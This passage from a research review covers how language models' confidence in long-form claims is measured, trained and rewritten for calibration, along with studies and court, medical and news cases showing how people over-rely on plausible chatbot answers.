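A one-page biography may contain thirty claims, and a single confidence score for the whole page doesn't show which of them to check. Each method therefore has to score claims separately, and some methods adapt to this better than others.

Comparing samples is difficult for biographies because two biographies of the same person can cover different things. One may mention the person's family while the other mentions their career, and this difference isn't evidence of whether either is true. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this by having a model split the text into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. A biography with seven claims and two questions per claim requires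 42 further answers.

The researchers tested semantic entropy on 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online. It separated true claims from false ones better than either a version of P(True) adapted to long text or asking whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only once the researchers discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims.

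Liu and Cohan's confidence measure falls only when another sample contradicts a claim. If a model invents a prize that no other sample mentions, the claim gets full confidence. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by generating questions that make the model address the prize directly.

Stated confidences are easier to attach to individual claims. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each, and checked them against Wikipedia. Of the 100 claims, 83 were supported, 5 were contradicted and 12 couldn't be settled. The average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, though one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 90%. The AUROC was a respectable 0.88, but five contradicted claims are too few to estimate it well. A list of short claims is also an easier case than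 ordinary prose, where a sentence may combine a date, a place and a cause.

A reader can see which sentence contains a hedge such as "probably" without splitting the text or making extra requests to the model. But the hedge may not show which part of the sentence is in doubt, and most models express little more than two levels of confidence, hedged and unhedged.

These methods are harder to check on long answers than on trivia, because someone has to decide whether each claim is true. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the claims first, without showing it the confidences. It marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts when they checked them by hand.

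## Training and rewriting answers so that stated confidence matches accuracy

Small open models tend to state nearly the same high confidence whether or not they are right. One remedy is to train the model with a reward that depends partly on its stated confidence. Another is to edit its answers without retraining it, by making a claim vaguer or adding a hedge of the right strength. Either can bring confidence into line with accuracy, but lowering every confidence by a similar amount can too. The results therefore need checking for discrimination (whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones) as well as calibration.

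### A reward that favours accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the confidence written beside the answer makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

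$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A correct answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so stating any other number lowers the average score. The remaining term, $p^2$, is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, 0.45 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%. An answer with a 20% chance scores at most 0.04 on average.

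Both parts of the reward are necessary. If only the penalty counted, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect score of 0, while an answer with a 70% chance of being correct would average −0.21 even if the model accurately stated 70% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out this weakness in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration.

The logarithmic penalty, $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also lowest on average when $q = p$, but it has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence would again do better, because it would earn 0.

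The squared penalty also rewards discrimination, though sometimes only slightly. The earlier model, which got 67 of 100 questions right, would receive an average reward of 0.340 per question by stating 100% every time, 0.449 by stating 67% every time, and 0.459 by stating 75% on the easier questions and 55% on the harder ones. In this example, a model could get most of the available reward without learning which answers are wrong.

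### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

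They compared it with training that rewarded only correctness and with a second model of the same size that learned to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The unfamiliar questions came from six other datasets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
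| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model's results match those of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point, removed nearly all the calibration error, and reduced the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Stating 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.235, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part came from giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

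RLCR's calibration error was still large on unfamiliar questions, but its AUROC of 0.68 suggests that the model had learned something about telling right answers from wrong ones that wasn't specific to HotpotQA. Training on mathematics instead gave weaker results, with an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.25 on five unfamiliar datasets. A version first trained on examples of written uncertainty analysis did better on both measures, but its accuracy on those datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

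The RLCR reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) more than the written analysis did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model's output raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but shortened the output from 249 tokens to 113.

RLCR also made confidence in competing answers more coherent. When the model gave different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 100%, as they should. On unfamiliar questions the total often exceeded 100%, so the model could still state high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

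### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training for accuracy and calibration with a single reward damages accuracy. They consider an overconfident model that is at least somewhat more confident when it is correct. Training for accuracy makes correct answers more likely, which raises the model's average confidence. Training for calibration has to lower average confidence, so it makes confident answers less likely, even though these are more often correct. The two aims therefore push the model's weights in opposing directions.

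This doesn't contradict the result that reward is highest when the model gives the most likely answer with accurate confidence, because that result applies only to the end of training, not to the steps leading there. But in their main proof, Ma and colleagues calculate the effect of changing confidence as if accuracy stayed fixed. Suppose confidence averages 90% on correct answers and 80% on wrong ones. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to correct ones raises average confidence by 0.1 points and accuracy by a full point, so overconfidence shrinks. The conflict therefore looks less fundamental than they claim.

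Experiments with DCPO are better evidence for separating the aims of accuracy and calibration. DCPO gives one reward for the reasoning and answer and another for the confidence stated afterward, and each reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens it applies to. During training, the model answers each question eight times. DCPO compares the confidence stated for each answer with a mixture of whether that answer was correct and what share of the eight were correct.

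DCPO penalises the absolute gap between confidence and target, not its square. If the target were only 1 or 0, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct would do best with a stated confidence of 100%, because the average gap would be 0.30, compared with 0.42 for a stated 70%. Including the group's success rate in the target reduces this incentive to state extreme confidence.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO and with RLCR, then tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 60.8% with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR. RLCR's calibration reward may not explain the whole gap. A model trained for correctness averaged 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for its confidence and 57.4% when it did, so the request alone lowered accuracy by three points.

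Compared with the correctness-trained model that also stated its confidence, RLCR scored two to three points higher on the three easier sets, but seven and four points lower on the hardest two, both editions of the AIME competition. The form of RLCR's reward may explain the lower AIME scores. At a given confidence $q$, a correct answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, which is only 0.2 at 10% confidence. A rare correct solution to a hard problem therefore earns little extra reward, whereas DCPO always gives it the full point.

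When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO but kept the rest, accuracy fell to 57.3% and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Besides lowering confidence, DCPO was better than RLCR at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones on the 2024 AIME, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.82, although that set is small.

### Overconfidence on unfamiliar questions

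Models trained for calibration are still overconfident on questions unlike those they trained on, and Lee and Lee (2026) focus on this weakness in *RL-ARC*. Their model outputs one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. They add two penalties to the RLCR reward: the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and the square of the confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong.

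The table compares results for Qwen3-8B in both studies. The mathematics tests differ, so figures are comparable only within a group of rows.

| Study and questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 56.5% | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| | DCPO | 60.8% | 0.13 | – |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
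| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Lee and Lee, unfamiliar questions | None | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | Correctness only | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Compared with RLCR, DCPO mainly improves accuracy, while RL-ARC mainly improves calibration on unfamiliar questions. Lee and Lee didn't include DCPO in their comparison. Ma and colleagues tested DCPO on mathematics and programming after training it separately for each, so their results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of question.

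The figures support Lee and Lee's criticism of RLCR, but an ECE of 0.17 hardly solves the problem. Training on mathematics seems mostly to have lowered confidence on unfamiliar questions. RLCR's AUROC was almost the same as the untrained model's, and RL-ARC's was only slightly higher. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC reduced the ECE from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16, while the AUROC stayed at 0.54. By itself, the penalty on wrong answers lowered the ECE to 0.15, with an AUROC of 0.53.

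RL-ARC's extra penalties also reward a model for understating its confidence. If both have the same weight as the original penalty, and the model can judge its reasoning no better than its answer, it gets the most reward on average by stating about 58% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct. This helps a model that would otherwise be overconfident, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

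Lee and Lee's results also cast some doubt on how well RLCR's discrimination transfers. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA, the model's AUROC was 0.57 on both HotpotQA and unfamiliar questions, well below the 0.69 and 0.68 that Damani and colleagues reported. The two studies used different test questions, which may explain some of the gap.

### Marking doubt before the answer

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one version of a model to state its confidence after answering and another to output an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. Unlike a confidence stated after the answer, the marker comes early enough that software could respond by searching for evidence that might change the answer.

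The reward for the final confidence is algebraically the same as RLCR's. On factual questions, training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a confidence of 35.8% would have produced a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to give correct answers higher confidence, on average, than incorrect ones. Some of this difference may have come from recognising which dataset a question belonged to, because the datasets varied greatly in difficulty.

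Guo and colleagues also tried rescaling the untrained model's confidences. This reduced the ECE from 0.357 to about 0.17, but more than half of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 50%. The trained model had an ECE of 0.036, and only 3.2% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 50%. However, the model was right only 27% of the time on that test, so giving every answer a confidence of 27% would have reduced the 3.2% to zero.

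This training changed the probabilities of the confidence digits but left the model's internal activations almost unchanged. Guo and colleagues infer that the base model already contained weak information about its accuracy and that training taught it to use that information when stating its confidence. Training for the marker changed the later layers much more.

The reward was 5 for a correct answer without the marker, 3.5 for a correct answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$, the average reward is $7p - 2$ without the marker and $3.5p$ with it. Including the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when $p$ is below about 57%. This resembles the open rubrics for evaluations, except that the threshold is set in training instead of in the prompt.

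After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38.0%, so about four in ten still had no warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of the gain may come from formatting, because the share of responses ending with the required answer line rose from only 59% to nearly all.

Guo and colleagues then combined the marker with a small probe of the model's activations to decide when to search. In one test, the system triggered a search for 88% of wrong answers, up from 15% before training. A system that always searched would reach 100%, so this figure alone doesn't show that the trigger could distinguish wrong answers from right ones. But in a comparison with other triggers, 80% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 53% of all answers, which shows that it could do so to some extent.

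Searching also improved the final answers. The model trained to state its confidence reached 41.6% accuracy while searching on 48% of questions, and the marker version reached 40.9% while searching on 61%. An untrained model that always searched reached only 28.4%. The comparison didn't include a trained model that always searched, so it can't show how much of the gain came from searching at the right time.

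### Making a claim vaguer until it is reliable

Rewriting an answer to be less specific can make it more reliable without changing the model. If a model is uncertain whether a treaty dates from 1947, "in the 1940s" is more likely to be true than "in 1947". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a way to choose how vague an answer should be. The approach uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set a level of caution by testing it on held-out questions with known answers.

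The method starts with 100 sampled answers to the same question, grouped by meaning. In an invented example, 50 samples give 1947, 20 give 1946, 15 give 1948 and 15 give 1962. The most common answer covers half the samples, and adding the two nearby years raises coverage to 85%. Another language model then writes a claim that fits the chosen years and excludes the rest, such as "in the late 1940s". The method adds groups by closeness rather than popularity because a claim that covered 1947 and 1962 but not the years between them would be awkward to write.

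The remaining choice is how much of the sample a claim has to cover. The researchers try different levels on the held-out questions and keep those that pass a statistical test for an acceptable error rate. If $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable error rate and $\delta$ the accepted risk that the held-out questions were misleading, the guarantee for a chosen level is

$$P(\text{error rate on new questions} \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta$$

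For example, suppose someone wants an error rate of at most 30%, accepts a 5% risk of exceeding it, and has 500 held-out questions. A level passes a simple version of the test only if its error rate on those questions is below about 24.5%. The margin allows for chance in which questions were held out.

The guarantee covers the average error rate, not any single answer. It also assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so it could fail on leading or medical questions if the level was chosen on neutral trivia. An answer counts as an error only if the automatic judge marks it as wrong, so the guarantee also depends on the judge's accuracy.

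Like other methods based on sampling, this one misses mistakes that every sample repeats. It leaves answers with those mistakes as precise as before and has to make other answers vaguer to meet the overall error limit.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B. On SimpleQA, sufficiently vague answers made this small model more accurate than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% right with ordinary answers. One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The original answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was a version that placed the birthplace in central or eastern Ukraine. The answer "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" counted as correct.

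That answer would be of little use to someone looking for a birth record. Jiang and colleagues measured the information in the rewritten claims and found that it fell steadily as coverage rose. Their method improved accuracy on SimpleQA more than abstention did at matched levels of caution, but the scoring did not penalize vague answers. A reader might prefer "I don't know" to another of their example answers, that the largest city in the United States is "a coastal city".

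The method makes answers more reliable by weakening their claims, but it doesn't show readers which of the rewritten claims are wrong. A vague answer can still be a sign of doubt, because the method uses the spread of the samples to decide which answers to weaken most. Sampling and rewriting take a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite claims directly. That model would need its own held-out test before anyone could offer the same guarantee for it.

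### Choosing hedges of the right strength

Hedging a claim preserves detail that making it vaguer would lose. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, choose hedges from a list that records how much confidence each one conveys. To build the list, they put each hedge into a set of sentences and had three language models rate how confident the sentences sounded. Each entry contains the average rating and how much the ratings varied.

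One method for rewriting answers first estimates the model's confidence from repeated samples, token probabilities or the original wording. It corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, then retrieves five phrases that match the corrected confidence. A language model works suitable wording into the answer. If the original answer states a date without hedging, but similar answers are right only 60% of the time, the rewritten sentence should express about 60% confidence.

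Yeh and colleagues tested rewriting on answers from five open models. When they estimated confidence from samples, rewriting reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. When they fitted the correction on one dataset and applied it to another, the reduction ranged from 30% to 62%. Prompting the model to hedge was much less effective.

The correction normally preserves the order of the confidence estimates, so it can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new wording may still separate them better than the original did, because if the original answers all sounded equally sure, hedges based on samples give readers information that they didn't have before. The method can't fix poor estimates, though. Estimates from samples worked best overall but required 20 answers to each question.

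The main weakness of the study is that its readers were language models. The same three models rated the phrases for the list and judged the rewritten answers, so the selected hedges may suit those models in particular. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones on an existing benchmark, but this comparison doesn't show that people would understand the rewritten answers as intended, or act on them sensibly.

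### Use in released assistants

It is unclear whether any developer uses these methods in a released assistant. Damani and colleagues published their trained models, but these are research versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Lee and Lee, as well as Ma and colleagues, also worked with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how such rewards would affect a frontier model. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate doesn't show how Google trained it or whether its stated confidence is calibrated.

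## How people judge plausible answers and act on them

Most chatbots don't display a confidence score beside their answers, so readers don't benefit directly from a well-calibrated model. They can judge an answer only by its text, how quickly it appeared, how good they think AI is, and what they already know about the subject. People often ask a chatbot because they know little about the subject, and then they have to rely on the other three.

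### The reader's confidence and the model's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from the text alone. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. Each model also explained its answers. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read 40 questions with the answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they took from token probabilities and didn't show to the participants.

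The participants' estimates were worse than the models' confidence on both calibration and discrimination. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of their estimates for GPT-3.5 was about 0.29. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' confidence but only 0.59 or 0.60 for the participants' estimates, so a participant would have trusted a correct answer more than an incorrect one only about six times in ten.

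Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, which lowered its accuracy to between 50% and 63%. Someone who had used these models for ordinary questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. But the choice of questions can't explain the poor discrimination, which doesn't depend on how high the estimates were overall.

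People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic weren't reliably better at judging answers on it. On GPT-3.5's answers, their AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for everyone else, and their calibration error was about the same.

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was correct, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. That ability, measured by AUROC, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence that the two did not differ.

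Steyvers and colleagues suggest that post-training may teach models to write explanations that make readers too confident, because people who compare answers tend to prefer detailed ones and models learn from those preferences. They didn't test this idea. They did find that readers take hedges into account, since an explanation beginning "I am not sure" lowered their confidence.

All three models are old. Newer ones are right more often, which would shrink the overestimation if readers' expectations stayed the same. Greater accuracy wouldn't by itself make the remaining errors easier to spot, and readers who have seen few errors may look for them less.

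### Speed, reputation and a conversational manner

Readers may also judge an answer by what they assume about machines. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this, each with 52 to 113 participants. In the first, people practised deciding which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another person and a robot make the same kind of choice, and rated how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used the same procedure to generate both sets of choices and response times, so the robot was neither more accurate nor faster than the person.

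The participants used some sensible cues. They attributed more confidence to quick choices than to slow ones, and more to correct choices (55 on average) than to incorrect ones (45). They could see the images themselves, so they had some idea of when a choice was wrong. But they also rated the robot's confidence higher than the person's (54 and 46), even though the two performed identically. In another version, where only the label differed, the ratings were 57 for "computer algorithm" and 48 for "other person". The gap was smaller for questions about which of two countries has more people (63 and 59), and there was no overall gap for recognising emotions in faces, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at that.

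To test whether expectations of competence were responsible, Colombatto and Fleming had people watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. When both were later right equally often, people still attributed slightly more confidence to the one that had done better before (59 compared with 55). This was largely reasonable, since a track record is legitimate evidence. In the earlier experiments, people had mistakenly credited a machine with a better record than it had, though that error shrank as they watched more choices. Chatbot users would have less chance to correct themselves, since they often never find out which answers were wrong.

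These results come from robots and algorithms making simple choices, so they may not carry over fully to chatbots. The effect of speed is especially uncertain because a chatbot's response time depends on server load, answer length and how much reasoning the developer allows. A reader could just as easily take a pause as a sign of careful thought. Whatever the reader concludes about the answer from a pause, the pause mostly reflects how the system runs.

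A chatbot's manner can also make false information more believable. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and got false information back, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the chatbot more credible when it was more conversational. The researchers attribute this to the conversational style weakening the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments.

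Liao and Sundar also tested ways of getting people to check information. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a verification button before they could continue, some could choose whether to click one, and the rest had no verification option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

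People who chose to click the optional button may already have been more doubtful, so their results are weak evidence that checking caused the doubt. The compulsory button is a better test because trusting people had to click it too. A bigger limitation is that the chatbot's information was always false. Any tool that made people more suspicious of everything would have looked successful, and the experiment can't show whether people who checked would have kept trusting true answers.

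### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can always decline to act on an answer, even one they believe. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to a chatbot makes people less willing to leave a question unanswered. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

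In the first experiment, participants with AI could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond about 10% of the time. The later experiments used recorded wrong answers from the same model. In the last experiment, these answers appeared automatically beside every question. Three experiments divided people into paid and unpaid groups. Participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for "I don't know".

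| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model, on request | No | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b: recorded answers, on request | No | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: payment rule shown with every question | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
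| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

"I don't know" nearly disappeared in every unpaid group with AI. Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, 27.5% of responses were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. If the AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of correct responses would have stayed the same, so some people must have given up a correct answer they knew or would have guessed.

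The marking may account for part of the fall in accuracy. Participants had to say what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and the list of acceptable answers includes "a car". The acceptable colours for the turtle in *Momo* include green, brown and blue. Someone who knew neither film could get both questions right with an ordinary guess, while someone who copied the model's answer to the first, a Fiat 500, would be wrong. The marking doesn't affect the study's main result, which is the fall in "I don't know" responses.

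The second experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. In the unpaid groups, average confidence without AI was 30, close to the 28% of responses that were correct, although the average includes questions that people declined. With AI, average confidence was 76 but only 10% of responses were correct, so confidence was about 66 points too high.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their confidence figures also fit a simpler account, in which the threshold stays the same and confidence rises past it. Under this payment rule, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The paid group with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so most of them were right to answer by their own estimates, but those estimates were wrong. If this account is correct,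 encouraging people to admit ignorance would help less than giving them a better idea of how reliable the answers are.

### What payment changed

Paying for accuracy made people somewhat more careful with the AI. In the third experiment, payment reduced the average number of questions on which they asked for its advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Correct responses rose from 11% to 16%, and "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8%. Among people without AI, payment also raised "I don't know" responses, from 32% to 41%, but didn't improve accuracy.

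Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available. None of the three paid experiments supported this. They conclude that payment and AI acted largely independently, which is true if the effects are measured in percentage points. In relative terms, payment made "I don't know" four times as common among people with AI and only about 1.3 times as common among people without it. Paid participants with AI were still far less likely to say "I don't know" than unpaid participants without it.

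The paid participants lost more money with AI than without it. In the third experiment, the group without AI got 27% of the questions right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, for an average loss of about 3 cents over six questions. The group with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong and lost about 36 cents, while declining every question would have lost them nothing.

These sums are small, and someone who could lose a job or a court case might check more carefully. The researchers didn't record whether people who rejected the AI's advice had looked elsewhere, so the improvement with payment could have come from independent judgment, a search engine or another chatbot.

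### What engineered errors can't show

The fall in accuracy doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the model got wrong. The results also depend on the model. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same six questions, the models were often right on five, but all three failed on the one about Monica's vehicle. If the model had usually been right, the same readiness to accept its advice would have raised accuracy.

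The researchers argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be explained as sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that or which model they were using, and anyone whose own chatbot had usually been right about films had some reason to expect the same here. Whether they were unreasonable to accept the advice depends on their past experience and on whether anything in the answers should have warned them. The experiments are convincing evidence that people fail to notice this kind of error, but weaker evidence that people generally defer too much.

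Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people's use of "I don't know" falls as far when the advice is usually correct. If it does, the drop would often be good, because a person who gets a correct answer has less need to decline. It would then matter whether people still decline to answer the few questions the model gets wrong.

### Consequences in law, health and news

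Court records contain some of the clearest cases of people acting on false answers. In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales ruled on two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that didn't exist. One was *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £89 million, in which the claimant's side cited 45 cases, 18 of which didn't exist. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking the citations, although checking them was part of his job.

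Such cases are no longer rare. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions involving material invented by AI. The count includes only errors that a judge or an opponent noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so it can't be turned into a rate.

In a randomised experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what the problem might be and what kind of care to seek. Some people used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which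 was no better than the control group.

Users often left out details needed for a good answer, and when the model's reply included a relevant condition, they often didn't include it in their own answer, so blind trust doesn't explain that result. Testing a model on its own can therefore greatly overstate how much it helps the public, even if nobody accepts a false answer. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and users may get better questions from newer ones. But users would still have to report their symptoms and pick out the important part of the reply.

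A case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* (2025) describes more direct harm. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent weeks in hospital. His doctors had no record of the conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what he had asked or what the chatbot had advised. The case shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is.

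The best figures for news measure errors in answers rather than harm to readers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was missing, misleading or incorrect sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The 45% figure isn't a hallucination rate, because a significant problem isn't always a false claim.

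In BBC research published at the same time, just over a third of UK adults said they trusted AI to summarise news accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. One set of figures covers assistants' answers to chosen questions and the other covers people's general opinion of AI summaries, so the difference between them doesn't measure overtrust. Still, the figures suggest many readers would accept a news answer without opening its sources.

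Professionals in news have made the same mistake as those in law. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which didn't exist. A freelance writer had used AI to prepare the list for a company that supplies material to newspapers, and nobody at the company or the newspaper caught the errors. Readers had even less warning than chatbot users, because nothing on the page indicated that the list came from an AI.

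### When deferring helps

Deferring to a model is a good policy when the model knows more than the person does. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were right on 51% of questions with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM 2. In earlier research, people without specialist knowledge scored about 35% on similar questions. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that following even these old models raised accuracy by 10 points or more.

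When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. They were partly successful in choosing when to overrule it, since the model was less accurate on those questions than on the rest, but their replacement answers were usually no better. Overall, they were therefore slightly less accurate than if they had copied the model every time.

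People accepted most of the model's advice both here and in the film experiments. The results differed mostly because the advice was more accurate in one setting than in the other. Accepting it helped people when the model was right about half the time and they knew little themselves, but hurt them when the model was almost always wrong.

People can also give advice too little weight, particularly once they have formed an opinion. In one experiment by Colombatto and Fleming, participants chose between the two visual patches before seeing the choice of another person or an algorithm. When the adviser disagreed, they switched only 29.5% of the time. Their odds of switching were about four times as high when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

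A low rate of switching isn't necessarily a fault here, because someone who always switched would have done no better than someone who never did. One of the two patches had to be right, and the researchers had matched the adviser's accuracy to the participant's, so on average each was right in about half of the disagreements. Participants switched more often when their first answer was wrong, so their own doubts were somewhat useful. The preference for the algorithm had no such basis, because it was no more accurate than the person.

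These participants had looked at the evidence and committed to an answer before they saw any advice. In the film experiments, people could ask the AI before they had thought about the question, and in the last experiment its answer was on the screen from the start. This might partly explain why the two groups differed in how readily they accepted advice, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

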